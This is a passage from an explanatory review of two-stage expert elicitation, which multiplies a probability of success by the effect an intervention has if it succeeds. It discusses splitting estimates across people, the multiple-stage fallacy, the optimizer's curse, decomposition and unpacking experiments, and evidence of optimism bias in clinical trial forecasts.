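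If success means any effect at all, then p is 50%, the average cut when the measure succeeds is 11%, and the product is the correct 5.5%. If success means a cut of at least 10%, then p is 20%, the average cut is 20%, and the product is 4%. The second product is 1.5 points too low because it leaves out the 30% of cases where the measure "fails" but still cuts accidents by 5%. Failures make up 80% of all cases, and the average cut across them is 1.875%, which accounts for the 1.5 points.

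| How the facilitator asks | p | m1 | p × m1 | Left out if nobody asks for m0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success is any effect | 50% | 11% | 5.5% | 0 |
| Success is a cut of at least 10% | 20% | 20% | 4% | 1.5% |
| p for any effect, m1 for at least 10% | 50% | 20% | 10% | Not applicable |

In the last row, the two answers refer to different events, which makes the result almost twice the correct figure. GSK's question about "any benefit" can cause this mismatch.

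The high threshold is more practical because a trial can test for a 10% cut much more easily than it can rule out a tiny one. But an expert may find it odd to be asked how much good a measure does when it fails, and a facilitator in a hurry may skip the question. It may be more natural to ask about three cases: no effect, a modest effect and a large one.

The threshold also complicates any test of the method. In this example, the expert's direct answer of 5.5% was accurate and the split lowered it to 4%, but a researcher comparing the two answers might conclude that the split had reduced optimism. Omitting m0 can also hide real optimism by bringing an inflated estimate closer to the truth.

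### Splitting across people

Gelman and colleagues also break up the question about the average effect, but they divide it among the people who receive the treatment. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a realistic effect for a treatment that is working as intended, and call it X.
2. Consider the range of effects under real conditions, such as 0 to X.
3. Turn the range into a distribution. The suggested one is a bell curve centred on half of X, with a standard deviation of half of X.
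4. Estimate the share of people on whom the treatment has no effect at all, such as patients who never take the pill or students who are not paying attention.

The average effect is then X/2 times the share of people the treatment affects. For direct interventions in medicine and social science, Gelman and colleagues suggest assuming by default that the treatment has no effect on half the people, which makes the average X/4. In marketing, where most people ignore most promotions, they suggest assuming no effect on 90%, which makes it X/20. Under the suggested curve, about one in six of the people affected are worse off, so the procedure allows for some harm without a separate question.

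They offer these defaults as a first guess and do not derive them from a collection of past results. The answer also depends heavily on what the expert takes X to be. In the coronavirus trial, if X is the benefit to a patient whose life the drug saves, X is 100 percentage points and X/4 is 25, the same as the doctor's figure. If X is the doctor's 25-point improvement, X/4 is about 6, and a trial that could detect it would need roughly 2,000 patients instead of 126. For survival, Gelman and colleagues count types of patient instead of using the shortcut. In a group of 1,000, an improvement from 30% to 55% could mean that 300 patients would live anyway, 450 would die anyway, and the drug would save 250.

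To count this way, an expert must specify who the patients are. In another of their examples, researchers screen patients so strictly that the drug can save 65% of them. In a broader group, where 60% would survive without the drug and 20% would die despite it, the same drug saves only 20%. Someone who applied the conditional effect from the strict trial to the broader group would overstate the benefit more than threefold, no matter how good their estimate of p was.

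The approach also helps check published results. One trial of a programme for young children reported a 42% rise in their earnings as adults. Gelman and colleagues point out that if the programme did little for many of the children, others must have gained 100% or more, which they find hard to believe.

Gelman and colleagues tried versions of the idea with three researchers at Northwestern University who were planning studies. Each researcher estimated the average effect of a treatment that worked as intended, then described the people likely to benefit most and least and estimated how many would fall in between. All three liked the exercise. One ended up with the same average as before. Another got an implausible average and thought they might have overestimated how many people would get the largest benefit. The researchers could easily describe the extreme cases but struggled to say who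 would be in the middle, and Gelman and colleagues take this as a reason to ask only for the range and the share of people with no effect. The interviews show that researchers can follow the procedure, but not that it improves accuracy, because nobody compared either estimate with the result of a study.

Splitting across people doesn't replace the question about success. A drug with a 50% chance of curing all of 1,000 patients, and otherwise curing none, has the same expected number of cures as a drug that is certain to cure 500 of them. But a large trial of the first drug has about an even chance of success, while a large trial of the second is almost sure to succeed. The useful next step for the second drug would be to find out which patients respond.

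An expert can be uncertain in both ways, and an analyst can multiply both discounts as long as they don't overlap. If a drug has a 60% chance of working at all, and would cure half the patients if it did, the expected share of patients cured is 30%. An analyst would count non-responders twice by taking an expert's average effect across all patients, given that the drug works, and then halving it.

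### Can multiplying make estimates too low?

So far the worry has been that two optimistic answers multiply into a very optimistic one. Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, worries that multiplying can make an estimate too low. He coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a tiny number.

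His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable, but objects to the probabilities Silver gave the later stages.

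Yudkowsky describes three ways in which such estimates go wrong. People fail to imagine how much their beliefs would change if the earlier stages had already succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so every stage they add lowers the result. If three stages each deserve 90%, multiplying them gives 73%, but a cautious forecaster who says 80% for each gets 51%.

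He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier stages had gone well, and that the alternative routes people had suggested seemed much less likely. He wanted more examples of how the approach performed before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter thought Kaufman had still underestimated how much an early success should change the later numbers. Kaufman gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful field, which would make revival more likely too.

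Others objected to the label itself, because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate for having stages without finding an error in any of them. One objector quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said the top forecasters used the technique all the time. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* reviewed the research and found weak evidence on both sides. Much of that research concerns sales figures and other time series, which have little in common with a chain of probabilities.

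Two-stage elicitation contains only one probability, so it cannot drive an estimate towards zero by adding stages. An expert who cautiously moves that probability towards the middle may even raise the estimate. If a measure has a 5% chance of working and the expert says 20%, the expected effect comes out four times too high, while saying 80% for a measure with a 95% chance makes it about 16% too low. Yudkowsky's worry about caution therefore applies mainly to measures that are likely to work, or to cases where the facilitator builds p from several steps, such as adoption, correct use and fewer crashes for antilock brakes.

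His other two worries concern m0 and m1. A checklist that surgical teams do not use properly might still save some lives because introducing it made the staff talk to one another, and m0 includes such effects. To estimate m1, a sceptical expert has to imagine being wrong. Someone who gives a drug a 10% chance of working should ask what the world would be like if it worked, and might conclude that the biology was more favourable than they had thought. A sceptic who doesn't make that adjustment will give too small an m1, and its product with the probability of success will be too low.

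### Choosing the highest estimate

Even if an estimation method is unbiased, so that its estimates are right on average across all the options, the highest estimate will tend to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that an option is more likely to rank first when the error in its estimate is positive. An organisation that always funds the top-ranked option will therefore tend to be disappointed with the results.

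Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The organisation picks the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. The overestimate for the chosen option is therefore at least as large as the error in the estimate for the best one. Since that error averages zero, the overestimate averages at least zero.

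The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much the estimates vary. In the simplest case, where the options are all equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. In the accident example, if ten measures are all truly worth 6% and the estimates have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the winner would look worth about 9.7% on average, even if none of the experts were optimistic.

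The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in quality, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected a simulation error that had made their figures too small. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, even though the organisation picks the best option 73% of the time.

Asking two questions affects this problem only by changing the random error. The winner will disappoint less if the split makes estimates steadier, and more if it makes them more variable. Errors that all the options share matter less. When every proposal depends on the same success probability, a mistake in that probability raises or lowers all the estimates together and gives no proposal an advantage, though it can still make the whole list look too good. Smith and Winkler mention this case for research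 projects with a common chance of technical success.

Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse does not mean the organisation chose badly. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and only its estimated value needs correcting. To correct for the curse, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior distribution, which pulls it towards the typical value for such options. Less reliable estimates move further, which can change the choice. If a typical measure is worth 6%, an unreliable estimate of 10% might move halfway to 8%, while a reliable estimate of 9% might move only to 8.7% and become the better option.

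Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions would come from. For p, a base rate is part of the answer, but an organisation can use it this way only if it has a separate estimate of p. The conditional effect is harder to correct, because correcting it requires a record of how large the effects were when similar measures succeeded.

Selection also happens before anyone interviews an expert. A company usually takes a drug into a large trial because it did well in a small one, and the drugs that did best in small trials are more likely to have been lucky. An expert who faithfully reports those results will give a conditional effect that is too high. The person who prepares the evidence dossier could correct the results first, but no single correction works best everywhere. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several methods for randomised experiments. Leaving the winner's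 estimate alone worked best when the treatments differed greatly. When they were similar, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure its effect with another.

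## Experiments on splitting a judgement into parts

The following experiments provide only indirect evidence about how experts judge interventions, because most of the participants were students who estimated almanac figures, chose between gambles or predicted when they would finish an assignment. None was a direct test of two-stage elicitation, which would randomly assign experts to give either a success probability and a conditional effect or a single overall effect for the same interventions, and later compare both sets of estimates with the results.

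Even indirect comparisons were uncommon in 2006, when a review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in the post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, found only a few cases in which researchers had tested split forecasts against a control group making direct ones. The post estimates that four forecasters could run a small test, with 70 yes-or-no forecasts, in under six hours. A test with real interventions would take far longer because someone would have to wait for their results.

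Splitting a question can make answers less scattered or move their average closer to the truth. Only the second effect reduces optimism bias, and many of the experiments measured error in a way that did not separate the two.

### Estimating quantities from their parts

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five estimation problems. About half the students answered each problem directly. The others answered questions about its parts, and the researchers combined the answers. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, students estimated the country's population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those that had a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used and the share that was colour film.

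The researchers scored each answer by the factor separating it from the true value, so an estimate five times too high and one five times too low both scored 5. The split answers were significantly more accurate in 9 of 13 comparisons and less accurate in one. In the first group of students, the median error for film fell from a factor of 21 to a factor of 2. Splitting barely improved estimates of the number of American families, which students who answered directly already estimated to within a factor of about 1.4.

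Because this score ignores direction, it can't show whether splitting corrected a shared bias or only removed wild guesses. Wild guesses were common among the direct estimates of American tobacco production, 64% of which were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split estimates. The size of the benefit also varied. The median direct error for tobacco was a factor of 103 in the first group, 18 in the second and 9 in the third, though the researchers changed the wording and instructions between groups.

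MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helped mainly because it spared people from guessing very large numbers. They mention that a misprint in the 1975 paper had turned 66.5 million postcards into 66.5 billion, and that later papers repeated the figure without question. To test this, they recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and gave them ten problems, four with small answers and six with answers in the millions or billions. The table shows the average factor by which the answers differed from the correct values.

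| Problem | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
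| World wheat production | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved five of the six large estimates and worsened three of the four small ones. The paper describes the gain on the large estimates as roughly 20-fold, but 20 is the median difference between the two columns. Dividing one column by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Only the gains for land area, car accidents and wheat were statistically significant.

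Splitting helped on all five problems where direct answers were off by a factor of more than 15, and hurt on four of the other five. It hurt most on the Argentine immigration problem, where participants disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total. Splitting that problem replaced one hard question with several, and the errors multiplied.

The largest gains in these experiments came from helping people with very large numbers, such as the figure for the world's wheat, which are hard to estimate directly. An intervention's effect is usually a percentage, closer in size to the number of presidents, so a doctor estimating a response rate doesn't have that difficulty. Very small numbers might be an exception. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate figures like "one in 10 million", which would matter for a measure meant to prevent a rare disaster, but their experiment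 didn't include any.

They also asked participants how likely each answer was to fall within 10% of the truth. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be this close, but only 10.9% were. With split questions, they expected 32.6%, but only 9.0% were. Overconfidence fell a little, but only because people became less confident.

*Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) reports a less encouraging result. Participants estimated almanac quantities by giving whole probability distributions, as SHELF's experts do, instead of single best guesses. One group assessed each quantity directly, another assessed parts chosen by the researchers, and a third chose the parts themselves. Splitting did not significantly improve the accuracy of the medians or the calibration of the distributions, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts.

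Splitting did change the direction of the errors. Direct answers tended to be too low and split answers too high. With direct questions, many true values lay above participants' 99th percentile estimates, and with split questions, many lay below their 1st percentile estimates. If the same happened with estimates of benefit, splitting would make them too optimistic. Two-stage elicitation partly protects against this because a probability can't exceed 100%. When failure has no effect, multiplying m1 by p can't increase it, whereas an estimate of cigarettes per smoker has no such ceiling.

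MacGregor and Armstrong attribute the difference between one group's large gains and another's lack of gains to the size of the numbers being estimated. They point to a third experiment, by Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993), in which splitting improved estimates of three quantities with at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, and it doesn't help much with predicting which interventions would benefit from splitting. Henrion and colleagues told their participants the US population, and the participants rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole, but these advantages were evidently not enough to make splitting help.

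MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also suggests splitting the same problem in several ways and reconciling the results. By the first standard, two-stage elicitation suits an expert who knows how often similar drugs fail and how well the successful ones worked. Someone who knows neither would have to answer two hard questions instead of one. Lawrence and colleagues' review adds that the parts may be less familiar than the whole and that extra questions tire people.

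The same review describes one experiment that did involve effects. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) had people forecast a series of figures that several special events had disturbed at once. The forecasts were more accurate when people estimated each event's effect separately. This is a reason to ask about each measure in a safety package separately, but the experiment did not separate the size of an effect from the chance that it happens.

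### Weighting two cases

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports the experiment that most closely matches the two-stage formula. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, and the researchers compared the probabilities students gave directly with ones calculated from their conditional answers. For example, when judging whether one city is larger than another, a student might give a 60% chance that the first city is a capital, a 90% chance that it is larger if it is a capital, and a 30% chance that it is larger if it is not. The calculated probability that the first city is larger is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%, or 66%. Replacing the conditional probabilities with effects gives the formula for the expected effect.

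The study included two experiments. The students answered the questionnaire more than once, which showed how consistent they were. The researchers scored accuracy with a rule that penalises the squared gap between a probability and the truth. The calculated probabilities were more consistent and more accurate.

According to the paper, the gain came from a reduction in random response errors. This fits the theory that a weighted average can cancel out some of the inconsistency in its components, but it isn't evidence that the method reduces optimism. The students had no reason to hope that one city was larger, so the method had little wishful thinking to correct. They also gave two uncertain conditional answers, whose errors could offset each other, whereas an expert who assumes that a failed intervention has no effect gives only one.

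### One probability or several steps

A facilitator can ask for p as a single number, or ask for the chance of each step and multiply the answers. The case for asking about steps rests on a bias that Bar-Hillel (1973) demonstrated with gambles in *On the subjective probability of compound events*. Participants chose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a combination of such events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Both estimates stayed too close to the probability of a single event.

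If a project has seven independent steps and each has a 90% chance of going well, the chance that all of them do is 48%. Someone whose judgement stays near 90% will be far too optimistic, and will underestimate the 52% chance that at least one step fails because each failure is unlikely on its own.

A single question about antilock brakes would encourage this error. In the invented example, each of the three steps had at least a 50% chance, but the chance of all three was 36%. If an expert answered 60% instead, the expected effect would be two-thirds too high even if the expert judged the size of the benefit correctly. If experts are asked about each step separately, the probabilities can be multiplied with a calculator.

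Knowing the steps well may not prevent people from overestimating the chance that all of them succeed. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave participants more experience with the component events and found that they still overestimated the chance of the combination. An engineer who has watched many safety devices reach the market could therefore know every stage's success rate and still overestimate a device's chance of passing them all.

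*The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique, whether one caused another, and whether people answered in percentages or chances. The results suggested that people use different strategies to judge the probability of combined events, so a facilitator can't correct for this by deducting a fixed amount from everyone's answer.

The argument for asking about each step reverses when an intervention could work in several ways. If a road measure has three independent routes to fewer deaths, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 49%. Bar-Hillel's finding implies that people asked for a single number would tend to give a lower figure. Asking only about the steps along one route would lower the answer further, which is the mistake Yudkowsky warns about.

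### Listing the ways to fail

Rewording a question can change the probability people give, even when the meaning stays the same. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In their experiments, breaking an event into its possible forms, which they call unpacking, raised its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowered it.

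An expert might give a drug a 30% chance of failing. The same expert would probably give a higher figure if asked for the chance that it fails because patients stop taking it, because the safe dose is too weak, because the disease has a different cause, or for any other reason. The list brings to mind causes the expert had overlooked, even though it doesn't change the meaning of "fails".

The experiments also suggest that naming failure as a separate case does little by itself. When there were only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them added up to 100%. An expert who gives an 80% chance of success will therefore tend to give a 20% chance of failure, so asking for the chance of failure instead will reveal little. The facilitator's choice of what to include under failure matters more. Tversky and Koehler also found that the summed estimates for the parts of an event exceeded the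 estimate for the whole by less when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking how many of 100 similar drugs would work may therefore make p less dependent on wording.

This gives facilitators an uncomfortable amount of influence. Listing reasons for success should raise p, just as listing reasons for failure lowers it, and the theory can't be used to tell which answer is closer to the truth. If experts usually start out too optimistic, listing reasons for failure is more useful, but it would make the estimates of an already too pessimistic panel worse.

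The choice of examples also affects the estimate. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes an experiment by Sloman and colleagues (2004) in which people judged "death due to pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" *less* likely than "death due to disease". The paper attributes this to unusual examples narrowing people's attention to those examples, even when the question explicitly includes everything else. A facilitator who mentioned only unusual ways for a drug to fail could therefore elicit a higher p than one who mentioned none.

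### Optimism about one's own plans

Estimates of time provide the best evidence on optimism, because people reliably predict that they will finish sooner than they do, an error called the planning fallacy. Kruger and Evans (2004) tried to reduce it by unpacking tasks into their parts. In one of their experiments, which Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe, people expected their Christmas shopping to take more days if they listed everyone they planned to buy presents for. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, credits this kind of unpacking with shrinking the planning fallacy, which would mean it reduced a bias and not just random scatter in the estimates.

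Later results are mixed. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students how long they would take to format a document. Students whose question mentioned adding italics and boldface gave shorter estimates than those given no details. Students whose question mentioned special phonetic characters, which take longer to insert, gave longer estimates than those given no details, but the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. Those whose question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, an early step, gave longer estimates than those whose question mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen, a late step. In a third study, mentioning typical steps made no difference.

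The students only imagined these tasks, so the experiments show that unpacking can raise or lower an estimate, but not that it makes the estimate more accurate. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to two surveys and found that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy.

In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking raised time estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance events and not from missing knowledge. If that holds for interventions, listing the steps might affect estimates of whether hospitals will use a checklist properly more than estimates of whether a molecule affects a disease, because the molecule's effect is already fixed, though still unknown.

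These studies unpacked the work to be done, but Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, 2000) tested something nearer to the failure question by having people describe how things could go wrong. In their first experiment, 81 students chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete it. They then predicted when they would finish if that account came true, and when they would actually finish.

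The worst-case accounts included almost six problems on average, and the realistic ones about half a problem. This difference had no significant effect on the final predictions. Students predicted on average that they would finish 1.4 days before the deadline after writing a worst-case account, and 1.5 days before it after writing a best-case one. On average they finished at the deadline, and two-thirds finished later than they had predicted.

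In another experiment, 100 students either wrote both a best and a worst case or wrote nothing before predicting when they would finish. Again the groups did not differ significantly, although students who started with the worst case predicted finishing 1.2 days early, compared with 2.0 days for those who wrote nothing. With about 33 students per group and widely varying answers, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Newby-Clark and colleagues argue that their later experiments detected effects with similar numbers of people, but the clearest of those effects was much larger.

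When 98 students wrote about completing their tax returns, a believable optimistic story led to predictions of earlier completion than an unbelievable one did. Believability made little difference to predictions when the story was pessimistic.

Newby-Clark and colleagues did not ask students for the probability of the worst case, and left them to combine the cases in their heads. Two-stage elicitation combines the cases arithmetically, so an expert can't describe failure and then ignore it. The study's data allow a rough check of whether this would have helped. In the experiment with both cases, the best-case dates averaged 3.0 days before the deadline and the worst-case dates 0.4 days, while students finished about 0.7 days early. Weighting the two cases equally gives 1.7 days, which is no better than the students' own final predictions. Matching the actual 0.7 days would require a weight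 of almost 90% on the worst case, yet the students rated the best case as more plausible.

The check is crude, because most assignments go neither perfectly nor terribly, but it suggests that multiplication does little for people who underestimate the probability of failure. They need a better source for that probability. An earlier experiment by Buehler and colleagues, described by Newby-Clark and colleagues, had some success when students worked out when they typically finished similar tasks and then imagined finishing the current one at the same point. It is unclear whether the imagined scenario or the attention to past behaviour made the difference. If it was the attention to past behaviour, that would favour giving experts base rates before asking for p.

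Outsiders responded very differently. In the last experiment, 98 other students each read one of the tax stories and predicted when its writer had actually finished. They guessed 22 days before the deadline after an optimistic story and 6 days after a pessimistic one, even though they knew the researchers had told the writers which kind to produce. Where the researchers had completion dates to compare, readers of optimistic stories guessed about nine days too early and readers of pessimistic stories about seven days too late, so both groups overreacted. The readers showed no overall optimism, but only because half had read each kind of story.

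This supports GSK's practice of including experts from outside the project on a panel for a new drug, since they may take a description of failure more seriously than the drug's developers do. It also makes the choice of evidence more important, because outsiders can be swayed in either direction. The comparison is imperfect because the writers knew more about their own habits than the readers did.

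Newby-Clark and colleagues suspect that people dismiss bad scenarios when they want a good outcome and believe they can control it. They contrast their results with a study by Hoch (1985), in which graduating students who explained why their job search might go badly did change their forecasts. Job seekers have less control over the outcome than people writing an essay. By that reasoning, a drug's developers might take a scenario about unfavourable biology seriously but still dismiss one about slow recruitment, which they expect to fix.

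Professionals also use scenarios when the plans are not purely their own. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports three field experiments with experts who judged long-range investments. The experts judged an investment according to how well it fared in each scenario, and considering several scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall. This setting is much closer to a safety panel than students with homework are, but the finding concerns what the experts judged, not how accurate they were.

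If experts' judgement follows the scenario in front of them, asking for an overall figure just after they have described a success could raise that figure. Showing them the calculated estimate and inviting them to reconsider could undo part of the correction gained by splitting the question. In an experiment described by MacGregor and Armstrong, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1991) found that people with two estimates from different methods generally settled somewhere between them. An expert whose direct answer was a 20% cut in accidents, but whose answers for effect size and success probability multiplied to 8%, might settle on 14% and lose half of the correction.

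## Forecasts checked against results

Besides running experiments, researchers can check what professionals expected of real interventions. Clinical trials make this fairly easy because planners have to assume an effect size to decide how many patients to recruit, and they normally record it in the trial's protocol.

### Planned and observed effects in cancer trials

*Assumptions of expected benefits in randomized phase III trials* (Gan, You and colleagues, 2012) compared the assumed benefit with the observed one in 253 cancer drug trials that ten journals published from 2005 to 2009. The observed benefit was usually smaller. The median shortfall was 13 percentage points for proportional changes, 8 points for absolute changes, and 1.4 months for outcomes measured in time, such as survival. The gap did not depend on industry funding or year of publication. Of the 253 trials, 62.5% were negative.

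Those shortfalls mix drugs that failed with drugs that worked less well than planned. *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* separates the two for 130 American trials published between 2007 and 2017. Of these, 28 (21.5%) found a statistically significant benefit on their main outcome. The review divides each trial's observed hazard ratio by the planned one, so a result above 1 means less benefit than planned. The median was 1.07 for the trials that succeeded and 1.32 for the others.

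Suppose the planners had assumed a hazard ratio of 0.70, which is a 30% reduction in the rate of deaths or whatever other bad outcome the trial counted. The medians then imply:

- Successful trials: 0.70 × 1.07 = 0.749, a reduction of 25.1%
- Unsuccessful trials: 0.70 × 1.32 = 0.924, a reduction of 7.6%
- All trials: 0.215 × 25.1% + 0.785 × 7.6% = 11.4%

The planned effect is 18.6 points higher than the average result. Correcting m1 from 30% to 25.1% removes about a quarter of that gap (4.9 points), and the rest comes from trials that failed. A planner who kept 30% for m1 but used the right values for p and m0 would have forecast 12.4%, only one point too high. Starting from a planned hazard ratio of 0.75 changes the amounts but leaves the proportions almost the same.

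Treating medians as averages is rough, but an earlier version of the same analysis offers a partial check. *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, by Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues, reported a median ratio of 1.26 across successes and failures together. With a planned hazard ratio of 0.70, that gives a reduction of 11.8%.

In this example, leaving out m0 and multiplying p by m1 alone gives 5.4%, less than half the average effect. The result is too low because "failure" here means only that a trial missed statistical significance, and many of those trials still showed some benefit.

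Planners may have become more realistic. The equivalent ratios for trials published between 1955 and 2006 were 1.34 and 1.86, though they are only roughly comparable because the older review sorted trials by whether their results were conclusive. However, only 9.8% of the newer trials observed an effect at least as large as the planned one, compared with 17% of the older trials.

### Luck among the successes

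The 25.1% for successful trials is probably too high, because chance tends to inflate significant results. van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, estimated this inflation from 23,551 trials in the Cochrane Database, a collection of medical evidence.

They started with each trial's z statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error). A z statistic equals the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Statisticians can't remove the noise from a single trial, but they can predict how much it widens the spread of z statistics across thousands of trials, subtract that amount, and estimate how the true effects are distributed.

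About 29% of the trials were significant at the 5% level. Half of those exaggerated the true effect by at least 29%, and a quarter by at least 92%. The median exaggeration was higher, at 56%, for results that only just reached significance (P between 0.01 and 0.05).

If the successful cancer trials exaggerated their effects by 29%, the true reduction among them was about 20% instead of 25.1%. (The correction applies to the logarithm of the hazard ratio, but simple division gives nearly the same answer.) The average for all trials stays at 11.4%, because chance raises the measured effects in successful trials and lowers them in failed ones, so m0 rises to about 9%. Correcting m1 from 30% to 20% now removes about 10 of the 18.6 points, so roughly half of the gap comes from overestimating the effect of treatments that succeed and half from ignoring failure. The share due to m1 is probably smaller,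 because large cancer trials probably exaggerate less than the typical trial in the database.

Low power also makes a trial's success a poor guide to whether a treatment works. van Zwet and colleagues estimate that the median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting the true effect, and that 12% of trials reached 80% power. A panel that uses the share of significant trials as its base rate for "the drug has some benefit" will therefore set p too low. If it also takes m1 from the significant results, it will set m1 too high, which may partly offset the error in p.

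The 13% figure gives another rough estimate of how optimistic planners were. Planning a trial for 90% power means assuming an effect of 3.2 standard errors, while 13% power corresponds to an effect of about 0.8. If the researchers typically aimed for 90% power, the true effect in the median trial was about a quarter of the effect they had planned for, though some of them surely planned less formally.

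### When a planned effect is not a belief

Investigators can plan for too large an effect without being optimistic. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* notes that investigators who know they cannot recruit enough patients to detect a small effect may assume a large one to make the trial look feasible.

Planners may also choose the smallest effect that would justify using the treatment. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, aimed for a hazard ratio of 0.75 in each of five treatment groups. According to *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial*, this was realistic because two earlier trials of one of the drugs had found ratios of 0.76 and 0.80. The planners also expected that raising five-year survival from 50% to 60% would make the treatments worthwhile. The target was therefore both a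 forecast and a threshold for usefulness, and someone comparing it with the result cannot tell how much each purpose influenced it. In the review of 130 American trials, 64.6% gave no rationale at all for the size of the planned effect.

A forecast of benefit can also fail because patients on the usual treatment do better than expected. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcome in randomised trials* examined 45 trials in childhood cancer. The control group did better than anticipated in 33 of them, and across all 45, control groups did better than anticipated by a median of 5 percentage points. The median difference between the new treatment and the control was zero.

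This matters for panels like GSK's that estimate the response rate on a drug instead of the improvement over standard care. In the earlier example, the expected response rates were 50% on a drug that works and 30% on standard care. If the true rate on standard care were 35%, the conditional effect would be 15 points instead of 20, even though the experts had been right about the drug. A facilitator can guard against this by checking the estimate for standard care against recent control groups.

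### Investigators' own probabilities

Asking investigators for a probability shows their beliefs more directly. The survey of principal investigators described earlier asked for the probability of a statistically significant result on the main outcome. Investigators from 740 trials replied, and 104 of those trials had usable results by the time of the analysis.

The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the trial succeeds and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The investigators also scored 0.25, so their forecasts were no more accurate than always saying 50%, even though they knew their own trials in detail.

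Optimism explains only a small part of that score. The average forecast was 16.3 percentage points too high, but subtracting that from every forecast would lower the score by about 0.163², or 0.027, to roughly 0.22. Much of the remaining error came from forecasts that were too extreme. More than a third of the investigators gave a probability of at least 90% or at most 10%. Forecasts above 90% are hard to defend, since a trial with 80% power has a one-in-five chance of missing the effect of a drug that works exactly as planned.

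Still, the investigators could tell good prospects from bad ones to some extent. Given one successful and one unsuccessful trial picked at random, there was about a 76% chance that the successful one had received the higher forecast. A funder could use this ranking while distrusting the probabilities.

Their forecasts about running the trial were much worse:

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
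|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Finishing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

Optimism about a multi-stage intervention may therefore be greatest at the stages people think they control, which fits the pattern in the experiments on students' assignments. For example, an expert on hospital checklists might judge the medical benefit fairly well but badly overestimate how many surgical teams will carry out the checks.

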